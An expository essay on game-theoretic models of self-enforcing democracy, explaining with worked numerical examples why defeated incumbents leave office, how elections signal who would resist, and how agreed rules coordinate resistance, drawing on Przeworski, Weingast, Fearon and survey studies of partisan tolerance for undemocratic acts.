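# Elections as signals of who would resist: vote totals in models of self-enforcing democracy

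## Why a defeated ruler would leave office

Political scientists call a democracy self-enforcing when everyone able to break the rules has an interest in holding elections and obeying their results, even without an outside enforcer. Adam Przeworski, a political scientist at New York University, introduced the term to the field in 1991. The subject is part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In one family of these theories, elections matter because everyone, including the incumbent, learns something from them about who would resist an incumbent who broke the rules. A defeated incumbent leaves because of this information. "Incumbent" here means the ruler or ruling party in office at the time of the election, and "revolt" means any costly collective resistance, from mass protest to armed rebellion.

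An incumbent who loses an election still commands the police and the army. A company that loses a lawsuit pays because the state will otherwise seize its assets, but when the head of the state loses an election, the people who would do the seizing take their orders from the loser. A court can declare the result binding, but it needs the police to carry out its order. The Stanford political scientist James Fearon observes in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006) that a country contains no third party that could enforce a contract against its own government. A writer at Good Authority, a political science site, finds it particularly perplexing that a sitting government accepts its own removal, given its apparent control of the military. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), calls it a miracle: "People who have guns obey those without them."

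Defeated rulers have often refused to leave office. Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, examined about 3,000 elections held since 1788. As of 2008, sixty-eight countries, including China and Russia, had never had a peaceful handover of power between parties as a result of an election. Countries that did have one needed nine elections on average before the first handover, then 3.4 more for the second and 2.3 more for the third. Experience may not explain all of this acceleration, since countries that reach a second handover may differ from those that never manage a first. First handovers are rare partly because incumbents seldom lose and partly, Przeworski finds, because those who lose often stay in office. Democratic constitutions have often been short-lived too. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian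 Institutions*, estimate their half-life at sixteen years.

Yet incumbents do leave, including some whom many expected to stay. Viktor Orbán, who had governed Hungary since 2010, lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Sasipornkarn and Janjevic (2026), in *Hungary election*, reported that he acknowledged a "painful" defeat. According to Michigan Public's *Hungary's Viktor Orbán concedes defeat, ending 16 years in power* (2026), worries about whether he would concede faded when he congratulated his challenger surprisingly early on election night. In Gultasli's interview *Professor Przeworski* (2026), Przeworski cites Hungary and Poland as places where governments lost elections even though they had learned to entrench themselves while keeping democratic forms.

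Defeated incumbents may leave office because they believe in the rules. Fearon doesn't rule this out, but he notes that liberal theorists since Locke have declined to count on virtuous leaders. He adds a less familiar reason for doubt, which is that when political competition is fierce enough, almost any faction can persuade itself that keeping the other side out is right. Theorists therefore usually argue that incumbents leave because the public, or some large part of it, would revolt if they stayed. But then the public's willingness to revolt needs explaining, because a citizen who protests alone can't remove an incumbent.

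### One hundred citizens

Suppose 100 citizens live under an incumbent who has lost an election but stayed in office. The incumbent falls if at least 40 of them revolt, and otherwise the revolt fails. Game theorists usually write this threshold as *k*, so here *k* = 40.

Now attach some numbers, which are only for illustration. The incumbent's fall is worth 10 to every citizen, whether or not that citizen took part. Joining costs 3, in lost wages and the risk of a beating. Those who join a revolt that succeeds also gain 5 from having been there, in pride or in standing with the neighbours. Each citizen then faces these payoffs:

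| | Revolt succeeds | Revolt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Joins | 10 − 3 + 5 = 12 | −3 |
| Stays home | 10 | 0 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Everyone staying home is one equilibrium, because a person who goes out alone is 39 people short and loses 3. Everyone joining is another, because a person who stays home gets 10 instead of 12, while the protest still succeeds with the other 99. No turnout in between is stable. If 20 people join, each of them would do better staying home, and if 60 join, each of the remaining 40 would do better joining.

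The example depends on the bonus of 5. Without it, "all join" is no longer an equilibrium, because 99 people are far more than the revolt needs and each citizen would do better to stay home, save the 3 and enjoy the result. This is the free-rider problem. A successful revolt would then be an equilibrium only if exactly 40 people joined, each of them indispensable, and it is hard to see how a crowd would settle which 40. Fearon suggests two ways out. Joining may become safe, even fun, once enough people have joined, as in Ukraine's Orange Revolution, the mass protests of 2004–05 against a fraudulent election. Or citizens may turn out because they would otherwise lose a shared reputation for resisting, which keeps the incumbent honest.

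Protesters can be safer in larger crowds. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, mention reports that the Syrian government ordered snipers to shoot ten people at each protest. A marcher's risk would then be one in ten in a crowd of 100 and one in a thousand in a crowd of 10,000. But safety only removes a reason to stay home, so a theory of mass revolt must also explain why people would want to join.

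With the bonus back in place, the citizens face a coordination problem, a situation in which each person wants to act only if enough others do. It might seem that sufficient hatred of the incumbent would settle the matter. It doesn't. Let the incumbent's fall be worth 1,000 to each citizen instead of 10. The top row of the table becomes 1,002 and −3, the bottom row 1,000 and 0. Joining a successful revolt still beats watching it by 2, and joining a failed one is still worse than staying home by 3. Leave aside the rare case in which exactly 39 others turn out and one person decides everything. Then a citizen who puts the chance of success at *p* joins only if

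2*p* > 3(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* > 3/5.

A citizen's decision to resist no longer depends on the value of removing the incumbent. Even if all 100 citizens loathe the incumbent, they will all stay home if each believes the chance of success is below three in five, and none of them will have made a mistake.

A public signal, meaning information that everyone sees and knows that others see, could raise *p*. Each citizen also has private signals, meaning information that only one person has, such as a lost job, a bribe paid to a clerk, or an opinion kept from the neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the effect of a public signal with a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student knows this, but each may think that nobody else does. When one student says it aloud, no one learns anything new about the instructor, but now everyone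 knows that everyone knows, and knows that too, and so on without end. This is common knowledge. When officials publish a vote total that people believe, they make opinions about the incumbent common knowledge in roughly the same way.

Even if it were common knowledge that all 100 citizens hate the incumbent, "all stay home" would still be an equilibrium, because each person needs to predict the others' behaviour, not their feelings. The citizens also need a reason to expect the same one of the two outcomes. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a couple who lose each other in a department store without a plan will probably meet, because each looks for a place so obvious that it must be obvious to the other as well. A feature that leads people to expect the same one of several possible equilibria is called a focal point, and the 50 percent line in an election is a good candidate. Nothing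 about a revolt changes physically when the incumbent's share slips from 51 percent to 49, but if everyone expects everyone else to turn out against an incumbent who stays on with 49, each citizen has reason to turn out and the incumbent has reason to leave.

### Three things people might learn from an election

In work on elections and revolt, "signal" can mean information about how strong each side is, when to act, or how unpopular the incumbent is. A single election can supply all three, so the differences are easy to miss.

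The oldest explanation is that an election shows how strong each side is. Przeworski describes voting as "flexing muscles". If people are about equally strong and equally armed, the division of votes predicts who would win a war. Suppose 70 of 100 citizens vote against the incumbent and 30 vote for. Both camps can then see that the incumbent's side would probably lose a fight, and that side can choose not to start one. Each vote represents a potential fighter, and the predicted winner depends on the ratio between the camps.

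Citizens don't need a vote count to know when to resist. If the law sets an election for the first Sunday in May and the incumbent cancels it, every citizen sees the breach on the same day and knows that the others see it. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats restraining officials as a coordination problem among citizens. Agreed limits on power help solve it by marking the point at which everyone should resist. Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, applies similar reasoning to elections. He argues that an electoral calendar and known rules can serve as the public signal for a revolt if an incumbent suspends the vote or blatantly rigs it.

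A citizen who dislikes the incumbent may not know whether others do too. In Little and colleagues' model, winning an election has no legal force and brings no reward in itself. The result is only a noisy public measure of the incumbent's popularity, which citizens use to estimate how many others would protest. In Fearon's model, vote totals play a related role by pooling what each citizen privately knows about the government's performance.

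An election can provide one of these kinds of information without the others. A cancelled election gives people a date for revolt but no vote totals. If an incumbent's supporters own most of the rifles, a heavy vote against the incumbent is good evidence of unpopularity but doesn't reliably show who would win a fight. An incumbent who officially wins may also be forced out. Little and colleagues contrast George H. W. Bush and Nicolas Sarkozy, who lost and left, with Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and Eduard Shevardnadze in Georgia, whom protesters drove out after fraudulent elections that they or their parties had ostensibly won. If people learned from an election only who had the legal right to office, the official victories should have kept Milošević and Shevardnadze in power.

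A rival account gives the threat of mass revolt a much smaller role. Its best-known source is again Przeworski, in the same essay as the flexing of muscles. Losers comply because they expect another election, have a fair chance of winning it, and would suffer heavy losses if they fought in the meantime. On this view, even a coin toss could keep the peace if each side expected to get a turn in office. How much defeated incumbents stand to lose then matters more than how many people would march against them. Przeworski recalls telling a reformer in Poland's communist party that the regime would lose a competitive election, to which the reformer replied that the important thing was what they would lose.

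A peaceful concession is not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct. Orbán may have expected mass protests if he stayed, or he may have expected a tolerable life in opposition and another chance later. In either case, observers see a phone call on election night and no revolt, because a threat of revolt that persuades a ruler to leave never has to be carried out.

Information-based accounts have other weak points that are easier to test. They require that people can know the true count. Fearon warns that if an incumbent inflates the totals in a few districts and pressures the press, citizens receive different signals about whether the reported result is honest, and the coordination problem that the election was supposed to solve returns. Even if everyone knows the count, it may not sway the people who hold the weapons. A party with poor electoral prospects and firm control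 of the army may prefer its chances in a fight, though its ability to fight depends on whether soldiers and police obey.

The vote count may matter less to a defeated ruler if the number of resisters no longer decides who wins. In the example, *k* was 40 out of 100, but a real threshold could be higher than the number of people willing to revolt. Przeworski grants that once warfare becomes professional and technical, votes no longer indicate each side's chances in a violent conflict, though he thinks they still show what people care about and what they would resist. Automated force, meaning surveillance, policing and weapons that need few or no personnel who could refuse orders, would widen the gap between votes and fighting strength more than any professional army has, because such armies are still made up of people.

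## Vote totals as a count of potential fighters

The oldest explanation for why losers obey an election treats each vote as a potential fighter, so the side that loses the count would probably lose a war as well. If the minority fought anyway, many people on both sides would die, probably for the same result. The minority therefore gives in, even if it doesn't respect the law or think the majority is right.

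### From Condorcet to "flexing muscles"

The French mathematician Condorcet gave this explanation in his 1785 essay on the probability of majority decisions. He wrote that people first agreed to obey the majority for the sake of peace, not to avoid error, and so had to place authority where the force lay. Przeworski quotes the passage in support of his own view. But as Pasquino (2018) points out in *Condorcet, Kelsen et la règle de majorité*, Condorcet was reporting other people's reason, and he thought it a poor one. He wanted votes to find the truth. His jury theorem states that if each voter independently has a better than even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows. If each voter's chance is worse than even, the majority becomes less likely to be right, and Condorcet feared that large assemblies would often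 be in that position. The argument from force doesn't have this weakness, because the larger side can usually win a fight even if its members are less wise.

James Bryce, a British jurist and politician, builds force into his definition of democracy. In *Modern Democracies* (1921), he requires voters to make up roughly three-quarters of the inhabitants or more, so that "the physical force of the citizens coincides (broadly speaking) with their voting power". Later writers sometimes credit these words to Herodotus, whom Bryce mentions only for the age of the word "democracy". The condition matters because a small electorate can produce a winner whom most people could throw out. If only 40 of 100 inhabitants may vote, 21 votes win the election, and the other 79 people could overturn it. Bryce asks whether South Carolina and the Transvaal, which kept their non-white majorities from voting, could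 count as democracies. His own list of democracies is looser than his rule, since it includes France and Belgium, where women couldn't vote. Perhaps he was thinking of the people whom armies recruited, but he doesn't give that reason.

Przeworski's 1999 essay emphasizes what each camp learns from an election. He describes voting as "flexing muscles." The losers see that they would probably be beaten if they disobeyed, and the winners see that a minority of 45 percent is big enough to cause serious trouble for a government that takes too much or cancels the next election. Dictators don't get this information from elections, so they need secret police to find it out. Przeworski prefers this explanation of compliance to the more familiar idea that people feel bound by a result because they took part in the vote. He writes that he knows of no evidence that taking part makes people comply.

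### How a vote can stop a war

If everyone could already see which side was stronger, a vote would add nothing. The danger comes when both sides think they would win. Londregan and Vindigni, in *Voting as a Credible Threat*, model this situation with two factions, L and R, that disagree about policy and can each threaten violence. If *nL* people would fight for L and *nR* for R, the probability that L wins is

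*nL* / (*nL* + *nR*).

With 55 fighters against 45, L wins 55 times in 100. So a majority at the polls only makes a side the favourite in a war, and a minority of 45 percent would still have a decent chance. The minority doesn't fight because war is destructive. A peaceful deal avoids that destruction, so it can give each side more than it could expect from war.

For example, say the factions are dividing something worth 100, the winner of a war takes all of it, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whether or not it wins. Suppose first that both sides know L has a 55 percent chance of winning. L can then expect 55 − 10 = 45 from a war, and R can expect 45 − 10 = 35. Both sides do better than war if L gets more than 45 and R gets more than 35, so L's share can be anywhere between 45 and 65. The width of this range, 20, is the sum of the two losses of 10 that a war would cause.

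Now suppose instead that each side thinks 65 percent of the country supports it. L expects 65 − 10 = 55 from a war, and so does R. Between them they demand 110, and there is only 100 to divide. Whatever deal a mediator proposes, at least one side would rather fight. More generally, let *pL* and *pR* be each side's estimate of its own chance of winning, and let *cL* and *cR* be the costs of war as shares of the prize. A peaceful deal exists only if

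*pL* + *pR* − 1 ≤ *cL* + *cR*.

The left side is the amount by which the two estimates sum to more than 1. Here it is 0.30, which is greater than the combined cost of war, 0.20.

The country then votes, and L gets 55 percent to R's 45. If both sides accept the count as a guide to how many people would fight, their estimates again add up to 100 percent, and both would again accept any deal that gives L between 45 and 65 percent. Both had been overconfident, R more so. R held out for 55 percent the day before the vote but now accepts anything above 35.

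If L knew that R was level-headed, L should take R's readiness to fight as evidence of R's strength and lower its estimate of its own chances. R should do the same, and the factions might then work this out without a vote. Londregan and Vindigni therefore assume that the factions lack common knowledge of both their rationality and their chances in a war. Each faction can dismiss the other's confidence as bluster or stupidity, but several million ballots are harder to explain away.

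The argument requires some reason to think that people who vote would also fight. Voting takes time, and a single vote hardly ever decides an election. Volunteering for combat is far more dangerous, and one extra fighter is also unlikely to change the outcome. Londregan and Vindigni assume that people who vote anyway are unusually likely to fight as well. If they are right, a vote count is better evidence of who would fight than an opinion poll, because answering a pollster takes almost no effort. It should also follow that elections reveal less about potential fighters where voting is compulsory, since people who would otherwise do nothing for their party vote too.

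Londregan and Vindigni find that even votes that don't choose the rulers can avert war. A ruler could hold a plebiscite, stay in office whatever the result, and use the numbers to work out how much to offer the opposition. This makes it harder to use the model to explain why defeated incumbents leave. If R is the incumbent in the example, peace requires that L get at least 45 out of 100, but L might accept ministries or money instead of the presidency.

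They also identify an exception in which an election makes war more likely. The arithmetic above suggests one way this could happen. Suppose both sides underestimate their chances of winning a war, each putting them at 40 percent, and an old arrangement gives L 35 and R 65. Each expects only 30 from a war, so neither fights. Then L wins 55 percent of the vote and learns that it could expect 45 from a war. R could hand over another 10 or 15 and still be far better off than if it fought. But if R refuses, perhaps because it doubts that L's voters would take up arms, L has a reason to fight that it didn't have before the election.

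### What a ruler learns about a rival group

In *Ethnic Conflict and the Informational Dividend of Democracy* (2024), Laurent-Lucchetti, Rohner and Thoenig try to explain why a few autocrats hold free elections to clear up a misunderstanding, even though they might lose. Their model has two ethnic groups of equal size, one in power and one in opposition. People who are strongly attached to their group are more likely to vote for its leader and to fight for it. Everyone knows how strong the ruling group's attachment is, but only the opposition knows its own. The ruler makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share of the country's output, and the opposition either pays or goes to war.

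Again some invented numbers help. Let total output be 100. A strongly attached opposition could expect 40 from a war and a weakly attached one 25. The ruler, whose own group is strong, could expect 40 from a war against a strong opposition, and the remaining 20 would be destroyed. The ruler can play safe by leaving the opposition 40, which either kind would accept, and keeping 60. Or the ruler can leave only 25, which yields 75 if the opposition is weak and a war if it is strong. If *q* is the ruler's estimate of the probability that the opposition is strong, the harsh offer pays when

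40*q* + 75(1 − *q*) > 60, that is, when *q* < 3/7.

A ruler who puts the probability below about 43 percent will therefore make the harsh offer, and war follows if the opposition turns out to be strong.

A free election reveals whether the opposition is strong or weak, because in the basic model a strong group and a weak one never get the same vote share. The winner can then offer the loser exactly what the loser would expect from war, and the loser accepts. The election is risky for the ruler, because an equally strong opposition has an even chance of winning, and a defeated ruler ends up with 40 instead of 60. If organising the vote reduces the ruler's payoff by 2, the ruler does best by holding it when *q* is between 20 and 52 percent. Below that range the ruler is confident enough to gamble on the harsh offer, and above it the chance of losing office is too high, so the safe offer is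 better.

A weak opposition can lose from this peace. It used to get 40 from a nervous ruler, but gets 25 once the vote has exposed its weakness. Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues looked for this effect by using satellite images of night-time lights to estimate the income of ethnic homelands in 116 countries from 1992 onwards. When autocracies became democracies with majority or plurality voting, the groups in power gained income relative to the others, and the index of favouritism rose by about a quarter of its average value. They found no such increase after moves to proportional representation, where the loser keeps some power. They describe all of these results as correlations.

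Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues' evidence on war itself matters more for the idea that vote totals measure potential fighters, and it is rather disappointing. Democratisation in general had no robust effect on conflict, and only mature democracies had less of it. Yet the biggest gain in information should come with the first free election after a dictatorship, when the opposition's strength is most uncertain. They can account for the delay with an extended model in which early elections reveal strength only imperfectly, and that may be right. But mature democracies differ from new ones in so many other ways that it's hard to attribute their lower level of conflict to vote counts. They also cite some more direct support for the link between voting and fighting, from work by Chacón, Robinson and Torvik on La Violencia, the Colombian civil conflict of the mid-twentieth century. Its results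 fit a model in which popular support helps a party both at the polls and in combat.

The model also assumes that an autocrat who loses will leave office, which a theory of self-enforcing democracy has to explain. Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues accept that he would normally want to stay, but they assume that independent courts and security forces, or foreign sanctions, would prevent it. Their leading example doesn't test this assumption. Jerry Rawlings, who had ruled Ghana since a coup in 1981, held multi-party elections in 1992 and won with almost 60 percent of the vote, so he didn't have to choose between leaving office and defying the result.

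Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues disagree with Londregan and Vindigni about votes that don't choose the rulers. In their view, opposition leaders won't spend resources mobilising supporters for a vote that can't bring them to power, so the ruler learns little. In the example, a strong opposition can always get 40 by fighting, so it ends up with 40 whether or not it has shown its strength, and gains nothing from a good turnout. This result depends on assuming that the ruler makes the only offer and keeps everything that peace saves. If a strong opposition could bargain for part of the 20 that a war would destroy, it would have good reason to show its strength, even in a vote that decided nothing. Also, in Londregan and Vindigni's account, many people vote out of personal disposition, without a leader having to mobilise them. Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues cite evidence that collecting information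 was a main purpose of elections in Mexico and in Egypt under authoritarian rule. They seem right that a free election reveals more than a controlled one, but it doesn't follow that a controlled one reveals almost nothing.

### When the majority would lose

Pasquino objects to the whole tradition, taking aim at John Locke's version of it. Locke is usually taken to argue that a group must move where the greater force carries it, as if each member pushed equally hard. Pasquino replies that people aren't equally strong and that minorities are very often more powerful than majorities.

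Adding weights to the formula gives a sense of how much inequality it takes. Let *vL* and *vR* be the two sides' votes, and let *wL* and *wR* stand for how much fighting strength each side gets per vote, whether from zeal, training or better weapons. L's chance of winning becomes

*wL* × *vL* / (*wL* × *vL* + *wR* × *vR*).

Suppose L wins the election by 55 to 45, but R's supporters are twice as likely to fight. L's chance of winning a war is then 55/(55 + 90), or about 38 percent. R needs an advantage of only about 22 percent per vote (55/45) to have an even chance, compared with 133 percent if L had won 70 to 30. A landslide is therefore decent evidence about who would win a fight, even if the camps differ a good deal in zeal or weapons. Losers are most tempted to resist after a narrow defeat, when the vote is poor evidence of who would win.

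Other ways of voting might reveal more about who would fight. Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues quote an account of ancient Sparta, where a candidate's supporters voted by yelling as loudly as they could and clashing their spears against their shields. Listeners got some idea of the supporters' enthusiasm and equipment as well as their number. In a modern secret ballot, a person who would die for the party and a person who mildly prefers its tax policy each add one to the total. Turnout helps a little, since people who don't care at all don't vote, but many people who do vote wouldn't risk their lives in a fight.

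Differences in zeal don't by themselves bring back the danger of war. Peace only requires the two sides to agree on each side's chance of winning, even if that estimate is far from the vote shares. If both know that R's people are twice as likely to fight, they can turn 55–45 into 38–62 and strike a deal on that basis. War becomes possible when they agree on the vote count but disagree on how willing each camp is to fight. If L believes both camps are equally willing, while R believes its own supporters are three times as willing as L's, L puts its chance of winning at 55 percent and R puts its own at 71 percent. If each side would lose 10 by fighting, L demands at least 45 and R at least 61. These demands total 106, more than the 100 available, so the two sides would go to war even though both accept the vote count. This seems a real danger, because a party that has just done badly at the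 polls has a strong motive to believe that its supporters are more willing to fight.

Even when the sides agree on the weights, the deal they reach may not look much like democracy. An incumbent with 45 percent of the vote and most of the rifles can demand more than a defeated party normally keeps, possibly including the office itself. Bryce wrote, for example, that in many of the Central and South American republics of his day, real power belonged to whoever controlled the army, whatever rights voters had under the constitution.

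Przeworski concedes that votes stop predicting the winner once war is professional and technical, which means that differences in fighting strength can matter more than differences in numbers. Machines that fight without soldiers would add to one side's strength without adding a single vote. The concession is bigger than its single sentence in the essay suggests, because most states had professional armies long before 1999. The plain version of "flexing muscles" therefore fits a country of farmers with muskets better than it fits most places that hold elections today.

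Przeworski keeps the weaker claim that votes still show who would mutiny and against what. He suggests that this is why people worry about support for extremist parties, even when those parties have no chance of governing. In the bargaining example, the number of resisters could still affect the cost of war even if it no longer affected who won. An incumbent who was certain to win but expected to lose 30 out of 100 in strikes, sabotage and fighting should still accept any peaceful deal worth more than 70. A vote total can help the incumbent guess whether that loss will be nearer 30 or nearer 3, but only roughly, because a ballot records which party someone prefers and not which decree would make that person protest.

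## Agreed rules as a trigger for joint resistance

Citizens can agree beforehand on which abuses they would resist together, and Weingast based his 1997 theory on this possibility. The groups that agree may dislike each other, and none of them needs to estimate who would win a civil war.

### An incumbent and two groups

The game's three players are an incumbent and two groups of citizens, A and B. The incumbent moves first and can either respect everyone's rights or violate those of one group, for instance by seizing its land or closing its newspapers. The groups then choose at the same time whether to acquiesce or challenge. The incumbent falls only if both challenge, so a group that challenges alone suffers for it and achieves nothing.

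The following payoffs are invented. Each group gets 10 if its rights are safe and 4 if the incumbent gets away with violating them. Challenging costs a group 1, whether or not it works. The incumbent gets 4 from ruling within the limits, 8 from a successful violation and 0 if both groups challenge. After an attack on A, the groups face these payoffs:

| | B acquiesces | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
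| A acquiesces | A gets 4, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 9 |
| A challenges | A gets 3, B gets 10 | A gets 9, B gets 9 |

B does better by acquiescing whatever A does. A can work this out, so A acquiesces too and keeps 4 instead of 3. The incumbent collects 8. An attack on B would go the same way with the roles reversed, so the game has one equilibrium with A as the victim and another with B as the victim.

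The model also has an equilibrium in which the incumbent behaves well because both groups plan to challenge any violation. As long as no violation happens, nobody gains by changing plans. But B's threat isn't believable, because if the incumbent attacked A anyway, B's payoff would be 1 higher if it didn't challenge.

An incumbent who attacked both groups at once would run a greater risk, because both might challenge. Each group would get 4 by acquiescing, 3 by challenging alone and 9 if both challenged, which is the same coordination problem the hundred citizens faced. If the incumbent attacks only one group, the other has no reason to act.

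The incumbent can also share the spoils with B. If B receives 2 of the incumbent's 8, B ends up with 12, the incumbent with 6 and A with 4. In a game played once, the incumbent gives up the 2 needlessly, because B would have stood aside anyway. Sharing makes more sense when the same players expect to meet again.

### Why one group would defend the other

If the game repeats, the two groups can agree that each will challenge any violation, whoever the victim is. If either group fails to help the other, the agreement ends and neither helps again, so the incumbent can exploit one of them in every round. When B sees an attack on A, it therefore has to weigh the 1 unit of payoff it would lose by resisting against the risk of becoming a victim later without A's help.

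Let *r* be the chance that B is the victim in any given round after the agreement collapses. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight B gives to the next round compared with the present one. The weights on all future rounds then add up to *δ*/(1 − *δ*), and B loses 6 each time it is the victim. B therefore defends A if

6*r* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) > 1.

If B expects to be the victim half the time, B helps whenever *δ* is above 1/4, which doesn't take much patience. If it expects to be the victim one round in twenty, *δ* must be above about 0.77. If B is sure that the incumbent will always target A, it won't help, however patient it is.

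A bribe of 2 raises the right-hand side from 1 to 3, so when *r* is one half, B now needs a *δ* above 1/2. But B should be suspicious of the offer, because once the agreement has collapsed, B will stand aside without a bribe and the incumbent has no reason to keep paying.

Repetition makes secure rights possible but doesn't guarantee them. In another equilibrium, the incumbent exploits a despised minority forever and the majority does nothing.

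Weingast's main historical case is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s Charles II turned on the Whigs, the party that had tried to keep his brother James from the throne, and the rival Tories largely supported him. James then became king and used similar methods against the Tories. Leading Tories learned from this that *r* was not zero, and they joined Whigs to bring James down. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed what the king had done wrong, which gave the two parties a shared description of what they would resist next time.

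### What a written rule adds

The agreement between A and B depends on both groups recognising a violation. Suppose the incumbent arrests an editor who sympathises with A. A calls this censorship, but B believes the editor broke the law and does not resist. A concludes that B has abandoned the agreement, which may collapse even though B meant to keep it. The groups also want different violations to trigger resistance. Landowners may care most about confiscation and a religious minority about worship, and each would like the other to take risks for its own favourite right.

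A constitution or a pact between party leaders can settle in advance which limits on rulers both groups will defend. Neither group has to think these limits ideal, as long as it prefers them to having no common limits. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* draws three conditions for self-enforcing constitutions from the wider literature. These constitutions must publicly set clear enough limits on rulers, reflect a bargain that benefits rulers and citizens alike, and serve all the politically important groups. Weingast (2005) observes in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that such agreements often come out of crises, with the Glorious Revolution again as an example.

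No written rule covers every case, so someone has to say how the rules apply to a particular act. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, consider a society in which ordinary people punish wrongdoers by refusing to cooperate with them or by damaging their reputations. People will do this together only if they share a standard of what deserves punishment. An institution that states the standard can therefore change behaviour without commanding any police, provided that its rules are stable, open, universal and clear. This gives a court influence over a defeated incumbent even though it has no soldiers, because millions of people may learn from its ruling, at the same time, that the incumbent has broken the rules.

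Dragu and Polborn argue that agreed rules can also serve as a signal to the administrators whom a government asks to carry out a violation. If the law is common knowledge, each administrator can better predict whether the others will carry out the order, so publicising human rights law may help prevent violations even where courts are weak.

Elections fit this theory well because few violations are as easy to recognise as staying in office after losing. People can disagree about whether a tax is confiscatory, but there is much less room for disagreement about whether the incumbent got fewer votes and is still in office a month after the handover date, at least where people trust the count. The size of the defeat hardly matters here, unlike in the account of votes as potential fighters, because a 51–49 result makes it as clear as a 70–30 result that the incumbent has to go. Fearon later extended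 the argument from two groups to a large population of citizens.

The theory is harder to apply to elections than to land seizures, however. Weingast's incumbent belongs to neither group and could turn on either, whereas an elected incumbent usually belongs to one of them. If A is the opposition that has just won and B consists of the incumbent's own voters, the theory requires B to help bring down the leader it voted for. B's reason to resist was the fear of being the next victim, but the violation itself lowers *r*, because B may feel quite safe if its own party never leaves office.

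### Partisans who forgive, and partisans who don't notice

Partisanship works like a bribe that the incumbent doesn't have to pay. Suppose B values keeping A's party out of office at 5. The right-hand side of the condition rises from 1 to 6, and with *r* still at one half, B helps only if *δ* is above 2/3. Polarisation could also make B more willing to help, since a hostile party in power could do B more harm. If B would lose 12 instead of 6 as the victim, the threshold for *δ* falls to 1/2. But this second effect only applies to people who can imagine becoming victims themselves.

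Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tried to measure how much voters will give up for democratic rules. They asked 1,691 Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature. Each candidate had a party, policy positions and some personal details. Some also held an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party, ignoring court rulings by judges appointed by the other party, or prosecuting journalists who refused to reveal their sources. Because these attributes varied randomly and independently, Graham and Svolik could estimate how much support a candidate lost by holding an undemocratic position, without asking people whether they cared about democracy, a question to which nearly everyone says yes.

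Undemocratic candidates lost about 11.7 percent of their vote share. In match-ups that resembled real elections, where the candidates' policies lined up with their parties, the loss was only 3.5 percent. About 13.1 percent of respondents were willing to punish an undemocratic candidate from their own party when that meant voting for the other party's candidate. Democrats and Republicans were about equally lenient towards their own party's candidates.

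How much this weakens the theory depends on how many of the incumbent's supporters a revolt needs. In a country of 100 citizens split evenly between the parties, 13.1 percent of the incumbent's half is six or seven people. That is far too few if nearly all of B must join the revolt, as in Weingast's game. If any 40 citizens can remove the incumbent, the 50 opponents could do so without any defectors, though they would still have to coordinate.

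The experiment also differs in two ways from the case of an incumbent who loses an election and refuses to leave. Refusing to leave is a far plainer violation than closing polling stations, which suggests that 13.1 percent is too low an estimate of how many partisans would resist. But switching one's vote in a survey carries no risk, while people who join a revolt can lose their jobs or their lives, which suggests that the estimate is too high.

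Krishnarajan (2023), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, questions whether partisans make the trade-off at all. In survey experiments in the United States and 22 other democracies, people tended to see undemocratic behaviour as democratic when it served policies they wanted, and proper behaviour as undemocratic when it served policies they disliked. Partisans may therefore fail to see the violation, whereas Graham and Svolik interpret them as seeing it and tolerating it. This is arguably worse for Weingast's theory, because partisans who see no violation have no reason to resist, while those who knowingly forgive one could still change course if the stakes fell or the violation grew.

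Holliday and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Uncommon and Nonpartisan*. Around the 2022 elections, they ran repeated surveys with about 45,000 American respondents and questioned a panel of about 5,000 more than once. Overwhelming majorities in both parties opposed violations of democratic norms, and constituents of officials who denied the 2020 result were no more likely to favour such violations. Holliday and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from politicians acting against their own voters' views. The conflict with Graham and Svolik is smaller than it might seem, because people can sincerely oppose closing polling stations and still vote for the candidate who proposes it if the other candidate would raise their taxes. The surveys do suggest that the shared standard exists, and that the doubt is about how much people will give up to enforce it.

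### Lawful acts that look like violations

The agreement can also weaken when nobody has broken a rule. *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability* (Ingham, 2025) examines acts that comply with democratic rules but whose compliance is not common knowledge. Ingham calls an official's avoidance of such acts institutional forbearance.

The phrase comes from Levitsky and Ziblatt's *How Democracies Die* (2018), where it means avoiding acts that are legal but violate the spirit of the law. Ingham finds this definition unhelpful for explaining democratic decline. If respect for unwritten rules is part of democracy, then breaking them is already decline and can't be its cause, just as getting a divorce doesn't explain why a marriage ended.

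The refusal of Republicans in the US Senate to hold hearings in 2016 on Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee for the Supreme Court, illustrates both accounts. No written rule required hearings. There may have been an unwritten one, but perhaps it had already lapsed, since Democrats had earlier stalled some of President Bush's lower-court nominees. Ingham doesn't need to decide whether the refusal broke a rule, because even if it was legitimate, many people thought it wasn't, and everyone knew that they did. Holding the hearings would have been forbearance, since hardly anyone would have called that a breach.

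An act that may or may not break democratic rules does harm through what citizens infer about each other. Some people will defend the rules if enough others do, and some care only about their party winning. Both types can be found among those who object to the act and among those who don't. But an observer who believes the act was an abuse may conclude that the other party's supporters don't care about the rules because they accept it. The observer then expects less help against a real abuse and becomes less willing to resist one. Ingham calls this the seeds-of-doubt mechanism.

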